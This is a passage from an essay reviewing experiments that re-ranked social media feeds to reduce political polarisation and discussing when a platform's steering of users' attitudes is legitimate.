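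| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and curiosity | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
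| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 news organisations | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five combined | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The overall reduction in polarisation was small. The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties averaged about 40 degrees and narrowed by about 1.5, which was not quite significant by itself. Stray and colleagues estimate that a drop of this size would reverse roughly two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation.

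The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence. Even Add News didn't improve scores on a news quiz. People shown the rankings scored slightly worse overall than the control group on the experience index, which was based on whether they said they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, been affected negatively or seen content they thought was bad for the world.

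Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can improve some social outcomes without necessarily losing engagement. But in the study's supplementary tables, these changes in use are almost identical to those for the two Uprank Bridging rankings alone. On X, the effects of the five individual rankings varied from a fall of 0.51 minutes to a rise of 0.48, with an unweighted average rise of 0.13. The reported increase on X may therefore mostly reflect the two Uprank Bridging rankings.

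The extension worked only on computers, so participants' phones still showed the platforms' own rankings. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, but participants who saw the new rankings were no more likely than the control group to skip the later surveys.

### Who decided what counted as bridging?

Bridging content is, roughly, content that helps people on opposite sides of a divide to understand each other or find common ground. The study used more than one definition. For Uprank Bridging, software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, rated each post's text for six qualities, and the ranking used their average:

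Bridging = (reasoning + personal story + affinity + compassion + respect + curiosity) / 6

Affinity means referring to shared interests or outlooks. The second ranking also subtracted points for nine undesirable qualities. For example, it subtracted 1/6 of a post's fearmongering rating and 1/18 of its moral outrage rating. A personal story counted three times as much in a post's favour as moral outrage counted against it. The software's definition of moral outrage covers anger at anyone who seems to violate the writer's ethical standards, which includes a partisan's anger at the other party but also a mother's anger at a company that poisoned her town's water.

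Diverse Approval defined bridging by who would like a post. A language model predicted, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find it, and the lower number was the post's score. A post needed a score of at least 3 to qualify, so one with predicted ratings of 5 from Democrats and 2 from Republicans failed. The researchers did not systematically check these predictions.

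The two definitions can conflict. A courteous, well-reasoned argument for abortion rights might do well on the first and fail the second. An angry post about a corrupt official might appeal to both parties but lose points for outrage.

Fifteen academics judged a competition that produced three of the rankings, looking for ideas that were scientifically interesting and practical to test. The researchers chose the other two, which Jigsaw partly funded. Participants consented to take part but had no role in choosing the aims. In the recruitment notice, the researchers said they were "trying to make a better user experience" and would make small changes to what people saw, but they didn't mention polarisation. Researchers have good reason not to reveal what they hope to find, since it could influence people's answers, but a company that changed its feed permanently wouldn't have that reason.

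The choice of outcome also involved a value judgment. Someone's polarisation score falls if they feel warmer towards the other party or cooler towards their own. In the experiment, the two changes were about the same size, though neither was statistically significant on its own. Most people would probably welcome warmer feelings towards the other party, but it is less obvious that liking one's own party less is an improvement.

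The effects may also have differed by party. News knowledge fell by about 0.15 standard deviations among participants who weren't Democrats and didn't change significantly among Democrats. This was one of 24 comparisons between groups, so it could be due to chance. But if a platform found the same pattern among its users, it would owe them an explanation.

### Ten days on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested a narrower change in the summer of 2024. A language model checked the political posts in 1,256 people's X feeds for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. It flagged posts with at least four. After three days without changes, the researchers spent a week moving flagged posts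 down for some people and adding more of them for others. Two control groups kept their original feeds.

| | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after the study | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

All three measures ran from 0 to 100. The effects on emotions no longer showed in the survey after the experiment. The changes had no significant effect on how long people used X or how often they liked and reposted things.

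Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5-degree reduction as similar to the 2.1 degrees in this experiment. But Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, whereas the 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between warmth towards each party. The interventions also differed, since moving flagged posts down cut people's exposure to them by 91 per cent. Together, the experiments make it more plausible that ranking affects political hostility, at least a little. The longer experiment also suggests that the effect lasts beyond a week or two if the ranking stays in place.

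### What can a measured effect justify?

Piccardi and colleagues used much the same method to make some people warmer towards their opponents and others colder. So evidence that a ranking works doesn't show that its aim is acceptable. Suppose a platform's owner found a ranking that made users two degrees warmer towards the owner's favourite candidate. A large, careful experiment would make this more alarming, because it would confirm that the owner could do it.

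Evidence can still undermine a bad justification. If a company said it had changed its feed to reduce support for political violence, the six-month experiment would count against that justification, because none of the five rankings had a significant effect on such support. Scholars also disagree about whether disliking the other party makes people more willing to accept undemocratic behaviour. The company could instead argue that mutual dislike is bad in itself, but it would have to defend that view.

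Such small changes are meant to add up across millions of people. If their total effect is large enough to matter for a democracy, then the company has a significant amount of power over that democracy. A company might still say the changes are harmless, which is plausible only for each person taken alone, since hardly anyone would notice a shift of 1.5 degrees.

### Steering for Ana's sake or for other people's

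Thaler and Sunstein's argument is about making the people who choose better off, so it does little to support rankings designed to reduce polarisation, which are meant mainly to benefit society. Participants in the six-month experiment reported slightly worse experiences and no improvement in well-being. Someone who turned such a ranking off wouldn't necessarily be mistaken about her own interests.

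Steering people for their own good can insult them, a problem that steering them for other people's sake can avoid. Gingerich (2015) notes that the philosopher Jeremy Waldron saw "an element of insult" in Sunstein's support for nudges. If a curator hides poker from Ana on the grounds that she can't be trusted with it, she may well feel insulted. A rule against threatening other users doesn't imply that she is bad at running her life, only that other people also matter.

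The case for steering someone for her own good is strongest when the danger is serious and her judgment is impaired. In their earlier work on human values in recommenders, Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform may, or even must, withhold dieting videos from someone who wants them but seems to have an eating disorder. The grounds for interfering are much better here than when someone wants a third thriller. But the platform would have to infer a medical condition from her behaviour, which invades her privacy, and the inference might be wrong.

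A curator who steers users for other people's sake needs evidence that those people benefit, and a fair distribution of the burden. It also matters whether the curator targets what people do or what they feel. A platform can remove threats because they can frighten people out of a debate, without taking any view on how its users should feel about politics. A curator who ranks posts to make Ana like her opponents more is treating her attitudes as something to improve, and she may have good reasons to dislike a party.

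### What would make steering legitimate?

Ana should at least be able to find out that a curator is steering her, and why. She is unlikely to notice by herself. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, 74 per cent of participants noticed no effect on their experience, and others guessed at changes that the researchers hadn't made. An explanation of how the ranking works isn't enough if it leaves out the purpose. Parmer (2023) points out in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* that designers can rely on people's ability to guide themselves and still lead them towards the designers' own ends. Neither experiment shows whether a ranking would reduce hostility as much if users knew that this was its purpose.

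Ana should also be able to turn the steering off easily, without losing her contacts or the rest of the service. User satisfaction doesn't prove that the off switch works, since Stray and colleagues note in the same earlier work that even controls that do nothing can make people more satisfied. When the curator is acting for Ana's own good, a working off switch answers much of the objection, because any harm from using it would fall mostly on her. When the aim is to protect others, people who are already hostile may be the first to opt out. That could justify removing threats for everyone, but it hardly justifies stopping people from turning off a ranking that tries to change their feelings.

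A curator should give reasons that users with different values could accept. "This reduces threats" is such a reason, while "this makes people vote sensibly" is not. A curator can check this by asking whether they would accept the same rule if their political opponents were applying it. Before Piccardi and colleagues changed anything, their model flagged 34 per cent of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29 per cent in Democrats'. The posts may have differed, so the gap doesn't prove that the model was biased, but Republicans could reasonably want the model tested before a platform used it on everyone.

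People affected by the steering should have some say in its aims. If the aim is Ana's own good, she should have the main say. If the aim is to reduce hostility in society, people who don't use the platform also have a stake. Stray and colleagues drew up their list of values for recommenders partly through a workshop with about 40 participants. Of the 29 who identified themselves in a survey, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. Almost all the participants were based in the United States. The researchers tried to compensate by adding ideas from other traditions, including African philosophies that emphasise bonds between people.

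Their final list has 32 values, including both progress and tradition, and both entertainment and duty. Agreeing on such a list is fairly easy because it leaves open how much each value should count. To influence what people see, participants would also need a say in the weights, such as how much moral outrage lowers a post's ranking. The test of acceptable reasons would still apply to a vote, since a majority could decide to promote its own religion.

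The more people a curator reaches, the more it has to do to meet these tests. A church can openly rank posts by their religious value in a feed that people choose to follow, without consulting atheists first. A company that made the same ranking the default for a billion people would have far more to justify. The six-month experiment changed three platforms at once, which made sense for research. But if one company could do the same permanently, Ana could leave Facebook because she disliked the ranking and then find the same ranking on X.
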